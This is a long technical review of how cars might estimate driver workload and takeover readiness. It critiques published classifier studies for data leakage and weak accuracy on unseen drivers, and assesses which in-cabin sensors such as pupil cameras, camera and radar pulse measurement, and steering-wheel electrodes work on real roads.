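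When rating the tasks themselves, the typical driver strongly disagreed that the navigation display, the phone call or Gemini took a lot of mental effort, even though drivers missed about 50% more vibrations when talking. The researchers describe the ratings as generally in line with the objective measures, but this is true only of the sums and word memory, which drivers did rate as demanding. A classifier trained on self-ratings like these would have learned to treat a phone call as no load.

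### Load and takeover time

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which covers 143 papers published between 2016 and 2024, reports that researchers still disagree about how non-driving tasks affect takeover time. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request for the driver to take control and the driver's actual takeover action.

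Harder tasks generally lengthen takeover time, particularly if they occupy the hands or require a spoken answer. Watching a video or resting with closed eyes usually has less effect. But a task that loads one person may be easy for someone who has practised it. Passively watching the road for a long time also lengthens takeover time, and giving drivers a moderate amount to do can bring it back to normal. So the slowest drivers may be at both ends of the workload scale, and a rule that gives extra time only to those labelled "high" would miss the bored ones. Takeover time also depends on factors other than workload, such as anger, which lengthens it, and experience with automation, which shortens it.

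Takeover speed also depends on which senses the task uses. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* cites a meta-analysis of planned takeovers in which load generally slowed responses, but purely auditory tasks made little difference. A driver typing a message and a driver on a hands-free call could have equal workload, but the one typing has to look up and put the phone down before taking over. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes and hands might predict this delay better than a workload estimate.

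Drivers can take over quickly and still control the car less well. *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which drivers who had been reading a newspaper or watching a video reacted as fast as those who had not, but then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from their lane position. By contrast, the paper on silent failures describes an analysis in which higher load went with a larger safety margin, perhaps because drivers who expected to be late steered harder to make up for it.

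Even identifying which drivers have a high workload is difficult during automated driving. In the 2022 study, 37 drivers each completed 16 simulated takeovers after finding mistakes in a text, chatting, texting or monitoring the road. The drivers rated mistake finding the most demanding and monitoring the least. But their pupils were wider during chatting and monitoring than during the two text tasks. The researchers treated wider pupils as a sign of higher workload and discounted the effect of light because the room lighting was constant. However, pupils also narrow when the eyes focus on something close, which may be why reading and typing appeared easy. A car that relied on pupil size would have estimated a higher workload for drivers watching the road than for those texting.

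### Predicting the reaction from the eyes

Some researchers train a model to predict the takeover itself. For *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (August 2026), Wan, Zeng and colleagues had 42 people ride in a simulated Level 3 car at 100 km/h while they either watched videos and answered questions or read news and sent messages. Five seconds before a set point on the road, the car asked them to take over, sometimes because they had to leave by a ramp and sometimes for no visible reason. The researchers measured reaction time from the request until the driver pressed a "takeover" button.

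The researchers collected 168 trials but could use only 108, from 27 of the 42 drivers. They excluded the rest for incomplete eye recordings, lost signals and abnormal responses. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a car cannot exclude a third of its drivers, and the published accuracy does not cover those people.

For the remaining drivers, Wan and colleagues measured pupil area, the length of fixations, and the length of saccades (the quick jumps between fixations) in the five seconds before the request. They combined these into a score meant to reflect situation awareness, the driver's grasp of what is happening on the road. Small pupils, short fixations and long saccades raised the score. Each measure's weight, between 31% and 36%, depended on how much it varied and how much it overlapped with the others. The researchers did not test the drivers' awareness directly, and they call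 the score a proxy.

The type of task changed all three eye measures slightly but made no significant difference to reaction time. Drivers with higher eye-based scores did react faster, however. The researchers used several models to predict each trial's reaction-time class from this score, the driver's age, sex and experience, the type of task and the takeover scenario. The best model, an ensemble of decision trees called LightGBM, reached an accuracy of 0.818 and an F1 score of 0.837. (F1 combines the share of a class's trials that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.) The eye-based score contributed most to LightGBM's predictions, at 29.4%, followed by the takeover scenario at 17.7%.

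The test set was a random fifth of the trials, or about 22. The best model's accuracy of 0.818 matches 18 correct answers out of 22, and the runner-up's 0.727 matches 16, so the best model probably won by two trials. With so few trials, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. The researchers also split the data by trial rather than by driver. Each driver contributed four trials, so the model had probably been trained on other trials from most of the test drivers. The result justifies a larger study but is too weak to use for setting a handover time.

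### What the car should predict

What the car should estimate depends on how it will use the estimate. Workload is the right measure for deciding whether to hold back a text, because it reflects whether the driver has capacity to spare. The evidence that load impairs deliberate responses supports keeping optional messages away from a busy driver, even if it doesn't show that the driver is about to crash.

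Much of a driver's response time in a potential collision depends on the situation and not on the driver. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) examined rear-end emergencies and found that drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the urgency passed a certain threshold, and sooner when the urgency was greater. The paper contrasts this with the older idea that drivers take 1.5 seconds or more to react once the hazard appears. A car with radar already measures the gap and the closing speed, so a workload estimate could at most refine the timing of a collision warning. For instance, the car could warn a driver under high workload earlier when the gap is long, because the meta-analysis found the largest delays at long gaps.

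For a handover, a car should predict takeover readiness, which can be defined as a probability:

readiness = P(driver regains stable control within t seconds | driver's state, road situation)

Here t is the time the car can give the driver. Workload should be one of the inputs, along with where the driver is looking, what they are holding, how long they have been passive and how difficult the road ahead is. Predicting the average response time would not be enough. Suppose a driver takes four seconds on average and the car can give seven. If one takeover in ten takes longer than seven seconds, one handover in ten will still fail. The definition also requires stable control, because a driver can press a button promptly and then wander across the lane.

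Labels for takeover readiness are hard to collect. An hour of driving provides hundreds of windows of data for a workload classifier, but Wan and colleagues got only four takeovers from each driver, and measured each one only by when the driver pressed the button. They recommend that future studies also measure braking, lane deviation and the time until the driver has steady manual control. To predict readiness, a manufacturer would need those measurements from a great many takeovers, including enough of the rare bad ones for a model to learn what precedes them.

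## How accurate are the classifiers on drivers they have not seen?

A car that predicts workload or takeover readiness has to do so for drivers who were not in the training data. Classifiers' accuracy on these drivers is much lower than their headline scores. On one public simulator dataset, the best of thirteen models was right about 76% of the time on new drivers, compared with about 62% for always giving the more common label. Models fitted to a single driver score far higher, but usually in tests that are easier than real use.

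### What a test score refers to

To test a classifier, researchers train it on part of their data and score it on the rest. The simplest method is a random split, which shuffles all the windows and holds back a fifth of them, for example, for testing. Ten-fold cross-validation holds back each tenth of the data in turn. If researchers assign the windows at random in either method, nearly every driver ends up in both the training data and the test data. A leave-one-subject-out test instead holds back all of one person's data, trains on everyone else's, and repeats this for each person.

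*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) separates three questions that people often confuse: how well a model does on the windows already recorded, on a future recording of the same people, and on a new person. A random split answers only the first. The third applies on a buyer's first trip, when the driver is new to the model. The second matters once the car has learned something about its driver, and researchers have to hold back later sessions or days to answer it.

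Random splits flatter a model partly through leakage, in which information about the test windows gets into the training data. The most obvious route is overlap. Neighbouring windows share this fraction of their data:

overlap = (L − s) / L

Here L is the length of a window and s is the step from the start of one window to the start of the next. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured the effect of s on other kinds of sensor data. Increasing s from 2 samples to 100, with all other settings the same, cut precision (positive predictive value) in random-split tests by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper treats random-split scores only as an upper bound.

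Windows that don't overlap can also leak information from the training data into the test data. Skin warms under a sensor, electrodes shift and people tire, so two windows recorded a minute apart look alike regardless of workload. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends holding out whole blocks or sessions when testing within one person.

However, the effect is not always large. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) used near-infrared light to record blood flow in the brain during 23 tasks, and compared testing on shuffled trials with testing on held-out consecutive blocks. Holding out blocks lowered average within-person accuracy only slightly, from 59.9% to 58.6%, and four tasks accounted for most of the drop. So no standard correction would remove the inflation from a random-split score.

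### CL-Drive

The CL-Drive dataset is a useful historical example because *Multimodal Brain-Computer Interface for In-Vehicle Driver Cognitive Load Measurement* (Angkan, Behinaein and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of test for every model. The researchers recorded 21 people in a simulator with a moving platform. Each person drove nine three-minute scenarios, from a plain highway to a three-point turn and a narrow alley. They wore a headband that recorded the brain's electrical activity, electrodes for heart activity and skin conductance, and eye-tracking glasses. Every ten seconds they rated their workload from 1 to 9. Each ten-second stretch was one window, and a rating of 5 or more counted as high workload.

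Gradient-boosted decision trees performed best in ten-fold cross-validation. Using all four signals, they classified two levels of workload with 83.67% accuracy and three levels with 74.08%. On drivers who were not in the training data, accuracy fell to 71.48% for two levels and 47.10% for three.

Another row of the results provides a baseline for these numbers. A support-vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between classes, reached 61.88% accuracy using only the brain signals, but its F1 score was just 38.29%. If a model gives every window the label of the larger class, which makes up a share p of the data, its F1 is 2p / (1 + p) for that class and zero for the other. With p at 0.6188, the average of the two is 38.2%, almost exactly the published figure. The support-vector machine had apparently learned only which label was more common.

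Gradient boosting scored 22 points above that floor of about 62% in the ten-fold test, but less than 10 points above it on new people. With three levels, the floor is roughly 40%, so 47.10% is only a small improvement.

Leakage could explain much of the fall, even though these windows didn't overlap. With random folds, the training data would include about 15 of the other 17 windows from the same driver in the same scenario, and many of those would have the same label. Drivers also use rating scales differently. If one person rates most scenarios 3 and another rates them 6, a model that can identify the driver can predict "low" or "high" without detecting workload.

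The choice of test also changed which model was most accurate, so a team relying on the ten-fold results would have picked the wrong model for a car. With brain, heart and skin signals, gradient boosting scored 82.61% in the ten-fold test and a neural network using hand-made features scored 78.78%. On new people, the network scored 76.17%, the study's best two-level result for that test, and gradient boosting scored 69.37%.

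Another network had the highest accuracy on new people when classifying workload into three levels, at 64.53%, but its F1 score was 51.40% because it did worse on some levels than others.

Later models have not improved much on these results. In *UniPhyNet*, Qiu and Selvan (2025) trained a larger network on the raw brain, heart and skin signals. It scored 80.16% in ten-fold cross-validation. On new people, it scored 73.94% at distinguishing two workload levels, slightly below the 2023 network's 76.17%. *Neuro-Informed Joint Learning Enhances Cognitive Workload Decoding in Portable BCIs* (2025) reports 62.68% for three levels on new people, using the headband alone. That is up from 58.13%, the best headband-only result in the original study, but a car using this method would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

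### Other tasks and other sensors

The same fall appears in studies with different people, tasks and sensors, so CL-Drive's small sample of 21 drivers and its headband probably don't fully explain it. In *MOCAS* (2022), people did several tasks at once outside a car. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (Shahriar, 2025) used wristband data to tell rest from a test in which people have to ignore conflicting information.

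Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) used only a webcam in the largest of these studies, *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*. They filmed 72 people who simultaneously tracked a target, monitored gauges, answered radio calls and managed fuel tanks. They then measured head, eyelid, pupil and mouth movements in 60-second windows that overlapped by half.

| Study | Levels of load | Training data includes the same people | New people |
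|---|---|---|---|
| Angkan and colleagues, gradient boosting | 2 | 83.67% | 71.48% |
| Angkan and colleagues, gradient boosting | 3 | 74.08% | 47.10% |
| Qiu and Selvan | 2 | 80.16% | 73.94% |
| *MOCAS* | 3 | 72.33% | 46.13% |
| Sale and colleagues | 3 | 85.2% | 43.0% |
| Shahriar | 2 | 98.5% (see below) | 49.9% |

The gap of almost 50 points in the last row is odd, because Shahriar describes the test behind the 98.5% as one that also kept people separate, with 80% of them used for training and 20% for testing. If so, the two tests measured nearly the same thing and should have given similar results. Windows from the same people probably got into both the training and test sets. The 49.9% is the safer figure, and it is no evidence that the model could recognise load in a driver it had not seen.

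Testing on a random split can also lead engineers to choose settings that work less well on new drivers. In *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026) recorded blood flow at the front of the brain in 38 simulator drivers who did memory tasks of three difficulties. Overlapping time windows gave the best results under random splits, but windows without overlap did better on new people, where the best accuracy was 56.11%.

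Training on more people would probably help, especially if they varied in age, health and experience, and manufacturers might be able to record thousands of drivers, far more than these small studies did. But even with 71 people to train on, Sale and colleagues' model was only 10 points above chance when tested on the person left out. The correlation Oppelt and colleagues found between their model's output and task load in unseen people was also modest, at 0.37.

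Average accuracy also hides how much a classifier's accuracy varies from person to person. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example in which accuracy is 97.0% with shuffled windows and 71.0% when whole people are held out. The 71.0% is an average, and accuracy for individuals ranges from 50% to 95%. A manufacturer with such a model would be selling some customers a useful classifier and others one no better than a coin toss, and could not tell from the average which customers were which.

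### Four men on public highways

The strongest published case for personal models comes from the Level 2 study by Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, where personal models averaged 92.68% and general models 54%. The study took place on real highways, but the comparison is less clear than it appears from those two averages.

The drivers were four men who already knew the test car, a Toyota Prius with OpenPilot. Three were in their late twenties and one in his late forties. Each wore a wristband that recorded skin conductance, heart rate, skin temperature, pulse and movement. A co-pilot took them through 16 scenarios that varied where they looked, whether their hands were on the wheel and whether something unexpected happened. The researchers gave each 30-second window one of four awareness levels, from "low-low" to "high-high". Awareness is different from workload, because a driver on an empty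 road can be fully aware of it and still have plenty of capacity to spare.

They then trained models on different combinations of drivers. The averages below come from their published results for individual drivers.

| Whose data the model trained on | Average accuracy on the test driver |
|---|---|
| The test driver only | 92.68% |
| The test driver and two others | 85.35% |
| Three other drivers | 53.76% |
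| One other driver | 52.20% |

Mixing several people's data lowered accuracy by only about 7 points when the test driver was among them. Leaving that driver out lowered it by another 32 points. The headline figure of 54% therefore measures accuracy on unseen drivers.

Training on the test driver's data gave a model near-copies of most test windows, as well as information about his body. Each window lasted 30 seconds and started 3 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows shared 90% of their data. The researchers randomly assigned 70% of each driver's windows to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. For a typical test window, the chance that both immediate neighbours fell outside the training set was 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so about 91% of test windows had a near-copy in the training data. The near-copy usually had the same label, since a scenario lasts longer than 3 seconds.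 A model could therefore do very well by finding the most similar training window.

The personal models were trained on the test driver's data, which included near-copies of the test windows. The general models had neither advantage, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The personal models were also less accurate for drivers with more data. The man with the most windows, 2,158, had the least accurate model, at 87.52%, and the man with the fewest, 754, had the most accurate, at 96.52%. The other two fell in between in the same order. This would be strange if learning about the driver were all that mattered, because more data usually helps. A shorter session may contain fewer distinct moments to match, although four drivers are too few to be sure.

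The models may also have been partly detecting the position of the driver's arm rather than workload, because the wristband recorded movement and only some scenarios required hands on the wheel.

The general models' 54% accuracy is a real gain, since always choosing a driver's most common level would have been right only about a third of the time. But their errors differed between drivers. They caught 96% of one man's "low-low" windows and 49% of another's. A fairer experiment would record each driver on several days and test both general and personal models on the last day. The personal models would probably still be more accurate, but we don't know by how much.

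### Why drivers differ

People's bodies differ both at rest and under pressure. One driver's resting heart rate may be 55 and another's 85. Pupils get smaller with age, which leaves them less room to widen. Some people's skin conductance barely changes under pressure. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the pulse and limit how far it rises. Shahriar found wide variation between people in skin response, heart rate and skin temperature.

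Drivers also differ in skill and strategy. A merge that takes up all of a new driver's capacity may take up little of a commuter's, and a good classifier should then estimate different workloads for them. It is harder to handle equally loaded drivers who behave differently. One may slow down, while the other keeps the same speed and stops talking.

A simple model shows why this is difficult to correct:

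signal = bᵢ + rᵢ × workload + noise

Here bᵢ is driver i's baseline and rᵢ is how strongly that driver's signal responds to load. Suppose the woman's heart rate rises from 70 to 82 during her phone call, while a colleague on beta blockers goes from 60 to 63 under the same load. Subtracting the baselines removes the difference in bᵢ but not in rᵢ. The rises are 12 and 3, so a threshold of 8 would detect her load but not his. No baseline correction will help if the responses differ in direction, as with drivers who speed up under load and drivers who slow down.

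Both quantities also change within one person. Coffee, poor sleep, a hot cabin or a looser watch strap can shift the baseline from one day to the next. A model fitted to a driver's data on one day may therefore fit poorly a few days later, which is another reason to distrust a personal model tested only on the day it was trained.

*EEG-Based Cognitive Load Classification During Landmark-Based VR Navigation* (2025) found that age, gender, working memory and spatial ability did not predict how well its classifier worked on a given person in a virtual-reality task. The paper interprets this favorably, as a sign that the brain signals depended more on the task than on the user. But a manufacturer might not be able to tell from facts collected at purchase, such as a buyer's age, whether its model would fail on that buyer.

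### Corrections that need no labels from the driver

Baseline normalisation, which He and colleagues did with z-scores, is the easiest remedy and is worth doing, but it doesn't solve the problem. Angkan and colleagues divided every feature by its average in a baseline recording and then standardised the result. Gradient boosting still scored 12 points lower on new people when distinguishing two levels of load, and 27 points lower when distinguishing three.

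A car could improve its baseline gradually through Bayesian updating, which starts from what is typical and gives the driver's own data more weight as it accumulates:

estimated baseline = (k × population average + n × driver's average) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of trips so far and k sets how slowly the estimate moves away from the population average. With a population average of 72, a driver's average of 60 and k set to 5, the estimate is 70 after one trip, 66 after five and 62 after twenty-five. This keeps one odd trip from dominating the estimate. But the method still corrects only bᵢ, and if the driver's usual trip is a stressful commute, the estimated baseline will be a stressed one.

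A more ambitious approach is to train a model to use only features that work the same way in everyone. In one version, a second network tries to identify the driver from the features that the first network has extracted. Training rewards the first network for predicting workload and penalises it whenever the second succeeds:

loss = workload error − λ × identification error

The weight λ sets how much training prioritizes hiding the driver's identity over estimating workload. If it is too high, training may also remove useful information, because how a person responds to load is part of what identifies them. Another version first trains the model on unlabelled signals to learn their general structure. In the 2025 headband study, leaving out that stage lowered accuracy on new people from 62.68% to 60.77%. The stage's gain of about two points is useful but small compared with the losses in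 the table above.

### Jaguar Land Rover's road study

Jaguar Land Rover looked for types of driver instead. *Driver Profiling and Bayesian Workload Estimation Using Naturalistic Peripheral Detection Study Data* (Caber, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) studied 24 of the company's employees, four of them women, driving an electric I-PACE on public roads. After a 40-minute practice drive and an hour's break, each drove an 18-mile route through towns, on country roads and on faster main roads. All of them had taken an internal safety driving course, so they were not typical customers.

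Every 5 to 10 seconds, a ring of red lights came on near the centre of the dashboard, prompting drivers to answer the question "Is your instantaneous workload low?" They pressed a button on one finger for yes and did nothing for no. This method spares the busiest drivers from having to respond, but it also means that a driver who forgot about the light got a "high" label. The 5,264 prompts produced 3,730 presses.

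The researchers then went through video of the 1,534 prompts without a press. Junctions accounted for 39% of them, the behaviour of the vehicle in front for 14% and high traffic density for only 5%. But drivers on the same route at about the same time of day differed widely, with one reporting low workload at 33% of the prompts and another at 98%. The researchers sorted the drivers into three profiles by average workload, with eight in the low group, ten in the medium and six in the high. A questionnaire about driving style did not predict a driver's profile.

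Next, they tried to identify the profile from signals the car already records, such as speed, steering, pedal position and braking. A time-series classifier correctly classified about 65% of single 20-second sequences. When they averaged its output over each journey, it correctly classified 22 of the 24 drivers (92%).

That 92% does not apply to new drivers. The researchers split the sequences at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the model had almost certainly trained on other sequences from every driver it was tested on. Each driver had only one profile, so the model may have predicted the profile by recognising the driver.

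The estimate of workload from moment to moment had a better test. For this, the researchers used a Bayesian filter, which keeps a running probability that workload is high and revises it whenever new data arrives. They built it from the other 23 drivers' data each time. The filter first allows for the possibility that workload has changed since the last update:

predicted P(high) = 0.20 × P(low before) + 0.92 × P(high before)

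It then weighs this prediction by how typical the new signals are of each state:

new P(high) = h × predicted P(high) / [h × predicted P(high) + l × predicted P(low)]

where h and l are the likelihoods of those signals under high and low workload. Suppose the probability of high workload was 0.30. The first step raises it to 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.30, or about 0.42. If the driver then turns the wheel sharply, and such movements are twice as common under high workload, the second step raises it to about 0.59.

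| Method, on unseen drivers | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian filter | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Recurrent network | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Support-vector machine | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

The filter was clearly the best of the four, and it caught an impressive 85% of high workload with no camera or body sensor. Nearly four in ten of the events it classified as "high" were wrong, however. About 74% of the test events were low workload, so labelling every event "low" would have been slightly more accurate overall than the filter, though it would never have detected a busy driver. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which would inflate the result if they chose it using the test drivers.

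The probabilities used in the first step may be one cause of the false alarms. The researchers set them mostly by intuition, reasoning that workload can jump suddenly but takes time to subside. If the signals carried no information, repeated updates would settle at a 71% probability of high workload (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08)), although the drivers reported high workload at only 29% of the prompts. A suitable threshold can offset this bias toward high workload, but not equally well for every driver.

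Caber and colleagues could adapt the filter by changing those numbers, without retraining. Using the driver's profile raised the F1 score by about 15%. For one driver who almost never reported high workload, it rose from 0.23 to 0.95. These gains depend on knowing the driver's profile, and the study did not show how to determine it for a new driver. Using the type of road improved the ranking of high over low workload even more, and a car can read that from its map on the first day. But a map can't show how demanding a particular driver finds the road. The driver who rarely reported high workload found the urban stretches easy, while another found them demanding.

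### A few minutes of personal data

The remaining option is to use labelled examples from the driver to fine-tune a general model or train a new one. *Personalized Driver Workload Estimation in Real-World Driving* (Murphey, Xie and Kochhar, 2018) reported early results of this approach from light and heavy traffic.

In their webcam study, Sale and colleagues trained a separate model for each person and measured how accuracy changed with the amount of training data. With two one-minute windows at each of the three load levels, accuracy averaged 49.5%, compared with 43.0% for the general model. With eleven windows per level, it averaged 73.0% and was still rising. With that much data, individual accuracy ranged from 23% to 98%, so for some people the personal model was worse than guessing.

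The rise in accuracy may come partly from overlap between the training and test windows. Consecutive windows shared half their data. If the researchers drew the training windows at random, drawing more of them made it more likely that a test window overlapped with one of them. Accuracy would then go up even if the model learned nothing more about the driver.

In the same study, participants did the same tasks for two minutes at each load level before the main session. Models trained only on those short blocks scored 37.2% in the main session, barely above the 33% expected by chance. Adding the blocks to data from the main session made the models slightly worse. If facial movements change that much between two sessions of the same tasks, a model calibrated on a driver in the showroom is unlikely to be accurate for that driver on the road.

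### Where a private car would get its labels

Personalising a classifier requires correctly labelled examples of the driver under both high and low workload. In an experiment, the researcher can label them because they know which task the driver is doing, but nobody has that information in a private car.

The car could prompt the driver, but the Jaguar Land Rover drivers answered about 220 prompts each, which most buyers would not tolerate on one trip. At ten prompts a trip, collecting that many answers would take 22 trips. Unanswered prompts would also be hard to interpret, since a driver might ignore the light because of a busy junction or because the novelty had worn off.

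The car could instead label workload using events it already knows about, counting a connected phone call as high workload and an empty motorway as low. But a model trained on those labels might learn to detect speech or motorways rather than workload, and the car can already detect both. The driver's behaviour gives subtler hints. Someone who stops halfway through entering an address has probably just become busy, though they may have stopped because they remembered the way.

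The car could instead train on its own most confident predictions. This requires nothing from the driver, but it works only if the general model is already mostly right about that person, so the labels would be worst for the drivers who most need a personal model. If the model mistakes an anxious passenger's chatter, or a naturally fast pulse, for high workload, every trip will reinforce the mistake.

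Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggest that a car should start with a general model and build a personal one as data comes in. This is sensible, but they don't say how much data that would take, and it can't be determined from their four sessions.

### First trips and shared cars

On a driver's first trip, the car has only the general model, so the leave-one-subject-out score is the relevant one. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of emotion detection from pulse sensors, sets out a way to test models once some of a person's own data is available. It splits each person's data by day and tests three models on the later days. The first is trained only on other people's data, the second on other people's data plus the person's first days, and the third on those first days alone. A carmaker could publish the same three scores after one, ten and fifty trips, and switch to a personal model only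 once it was reliably better than the general model on days it had not been trained on.

A shared car also has to identify its driver. Suppose the woman lends her car to her brother, and it still applies her profile. Her heart rate without a task averages 70, with a standard deviation of 6, and his averages 80. When he is driving calmly on an empty road, the car computes (80 − 70) / 6, or 1.7 standard deviations above normal, and may treat him as overloaded for the whole trip. A phone, a key or a face camera could identify the driver, but couples swap keys, and one person's phone may connect while the other drives. When the car can't reliably identify the driver, it should go back to the general model, because using another person's profile can be worse than using none.

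Hire cars and car-club vehicles would be in that position nearly all the time, unless drivers could bring their profiles with them. Even then, a profile learned from one car's camera angle, seat and steering might not work in another car.

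## Which sensors keep working in a real car?

Even a model fitted to the right driver can't estimate workload without a good signal from that driver. Researchers can glue electrodes to a volunteer's chest, keep the lighting steady and throw away bad recordings, but a carmaker needs sensors that drivers will tolerate and that work in low sun and over potholes. Of the candidates, only the driver-facing camera and the car's own steering, pedal and speed data are already common in cars.

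### Cameras for gaze and pupils

Driver monitoring cameras usually light the face with infrared, which the driver can't see, so they work at night too. Some measure the pupils as well as gaze and eyelids. This makes a camera the most practical sensor for a production car.

Gaze data is harder to interpret as workload. In *Analyzing Gaze During Driving* (Kunst, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), 20 people drove a real car along the same route by day and at night, and their gaze spread more widely from side to side by day. Mental load also narrows gaze, so a classifier trained on daytime drives could misclassify night driving as higher workload. *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation* (Bakhchina, Arutyunova and colleagues, 2025) tested 685 people in a simulator and found that gaze measures worked best for telling stages of highway and urban driving apart,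 which a car can already do with a map.

Pupils respond more directly to mental effort, but light affects them far more. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* describes the iris muscle that widens the pupil as weaker than the one that narrows it. *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition* (Zhang, Malaval and colleagues, 2022) reports that thinking changes the pupil's diameter by about 0.5 mm at most, whereas light can take it from less than 1 mm to more than 9 mm.

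In steady light, a camera can detect the effect of workload on pupil size. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, used an infrared driver monitoring camera in a simulator where the car steered itself. The 38 drivers' pupils averaged 3.833 mm when they only monitored the road and 4.118 mm when they also did the 2-back memory task. Only three drivers' pupils got smaller during the task. But the researchers kept the scene at daytime brightness throughout. On a real road, driving into an underpass could easily widen the pupils by more than this 0.285 mm difference. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a simulator experiment with night driving in which lighting affected pupil size more than workload did.

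The obvious remedy is to measure the light and correct for it, as *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) suggests:

change due to effort = measured diameter − diameter expected in this light

This assumes that a given effort always widens the pupil by the same amount, but Zhang, Malaval and colleagues found that the effect varies with lighting. They had 28 people repeat sentences heard through noise, in near darkness, at 75 lux and at 220 lux. Pupil responses differed most clearly between hard and easy listening at 75 lux, and the researchers concluded that there was no simple way to make the measure robust to lighting. A car would also need to measure the light reaching the driver's eyes, which a dashboard sensor might not do accurately. It would still have to allow for the other influences listed in *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity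 Load Index*, including lack of sleep, caffeine and emotion.

Pupil size is therefore likely to work less well on the road than in the laboratory. When Oppelt and colleagues tested signals one at a time, pupil size beat heart activity by 0.10 to 0.30 AUROC on the n-back and the games. In simulated driving, it did worse than heart activity by 0.066, eye movements by 0.162 and facial expressions by 0.205, so a manufacturer that relied on the n-back results would have ranked the sensors wrongly.

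### Pulse by camera or radar

A camera can also measure pulse without touching the driver, because each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin of the face and slightly changes its colour. Radar detects the tiny chest movements that heartbeats and breaths cause. Both are attractive for a production car because the driver doesn't have to do anything.

In *PhysDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the sensors on real roads in Guangzhou. They recorded 48 drivers, half of them women, in three types of car and four lighting conditions. Each driver completed six five-minute segments, two on each of three kinds of road (smooth and open, smooth and congested, bumpy and congested). On each road, they sat fairly still for one segment and talked and moved about for the other. Chest electrodes measured their true heart rate. The researchers trained models on some drivers and tested them on others.

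| Sensor | Average error (beats a minute) | Correlation with true heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 6.29 | 0.61 |
| Near-infrared camera | 10.69 | 0.12 |
| Radar | 3.65 | 0.97 |

Most driver monitoring cameras use near-infrared light, but the near-infrared estimates hardly followed the drivers' heart rates, with a correlation of 0.12. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that new software will let its existing camera measure pulse.

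Radar was much better, though it generally costs more than a camera. Its error was about 13% larger on the bumpy road than on the smooth open one, and all the methods did worse when drivers talked. Radar also gave only the heart rate, not the timing of individual beats. When the researchers had the radar models reconstruct the heart's waveform and calculated the rate from that, the best model's error rose from 3.65 to 33.87 beats a minute. They suspect the cause was small timing mismatches between the recording devices. Until someone solves this, radar cannot supply the beat-to-beat variability that many workload classifiers use.

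Even an error of 3.65 beats per minute is about as large as the effect of workload. In Joyson's 2019 simulator study, heart rate rose by about 5% under the 2-back task, which is 3.5 beats per minute for someone with a heart rate of 70. Subtracting a driver's baseline would remove any error that stays constant for that driver, but not errors that vary with the road surface or the light. PhysDrive has no workload labels, so it can't show how often such errors would change a workload estimate from "low" to "high". Its drivers were also young, averaging 25, and mostly of East Asian descent, so it leaves open how well the cameras work on other skin tones.

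The biggest problem for colour cameras is exposure. In *Optimize-at-Capture*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded another 48 drivers on real roads in Shenzhen and Qingdao. A normal camera adjusts its exposure for the whole picture. Because the roof lining and rear seats are dark, the camera lets in more light and overexposes the face. Once the pixels reach their maximum value, no later processing can recover the faint colour changes.

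The researchers' solution was to take three frames in quick succession. The first two use a short and a long exposure, and the software fits a line through the brightness of the face in each:

brightness = k × exposure time + b

It then sets the third exposure to give a brightness of 140 out of 255. For example, if 6 milliseconds gives a brightness of 60 and 18 milliseconds gives 156, then k is 8, b is 12 and the right exposure is (140 − 12) / 8, or 16 milliseconds.

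This cut the average error from 14.1 beats a minute to 7.79. Even then, the estimate was within 5 beats of the true rate only 57.2% of the time, up from 24.9%. On one seven-minute drive with ordinary passing shadows, the error was 0.81 beats a minute. The method fails in near darkness because taking three frames in place of one limits each exposure to about 22 milliseconds. In heavy rain at dusk, the ordinary automatic setting did better because it could expose for 67 milliseconds.

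### The 2019 steering wheel and seatbelt

Joyson Safety Systems, which makes steering wheels, tried sensors that touch the driver but need no preparation. In the study by Ripper and colleagues, five employees in Berlin drove a small fixed simulator every morning and evening for five days. Each drive began and ended with six minutes of plain driving. In between, they did the 0-back, 1-back and 2-back tasks for six minutes each, in varying order.

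Electrodes on the two sides of the steering wheel rim recorded the heart's electrical activity and timed the gaps between beats to within about 4 milliseconds. A prototype seatbelt with a thin sensor in its chest section gave only an average heart rate over 30 seconds.

Heart rate rose with task difficulty, but it was also 7.1 beats a minute higher in the morning than in the evening, about twice the effect of the 2-back. To remove such shifts, the researchers rescaled each drive's data using the lowest value from the first plain section and the highest value from the 2-back section. A car could not do this, because the rescaling requires knowing in advance how strongly the driver will respond on that trip to the load the car is trying to detect.

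With that help, a decision tree using heart rate, its beat-to-beat variability and the variation in lane position reached 79.2% accuracy overall and up to 88.4% for individual drivers. Ripper and colleagues do not describe testing the tree on drives left out of its training. They had also planned to use steering reversals, but dropped them because the reversal rate was almost the same with the 2-back task as without it.

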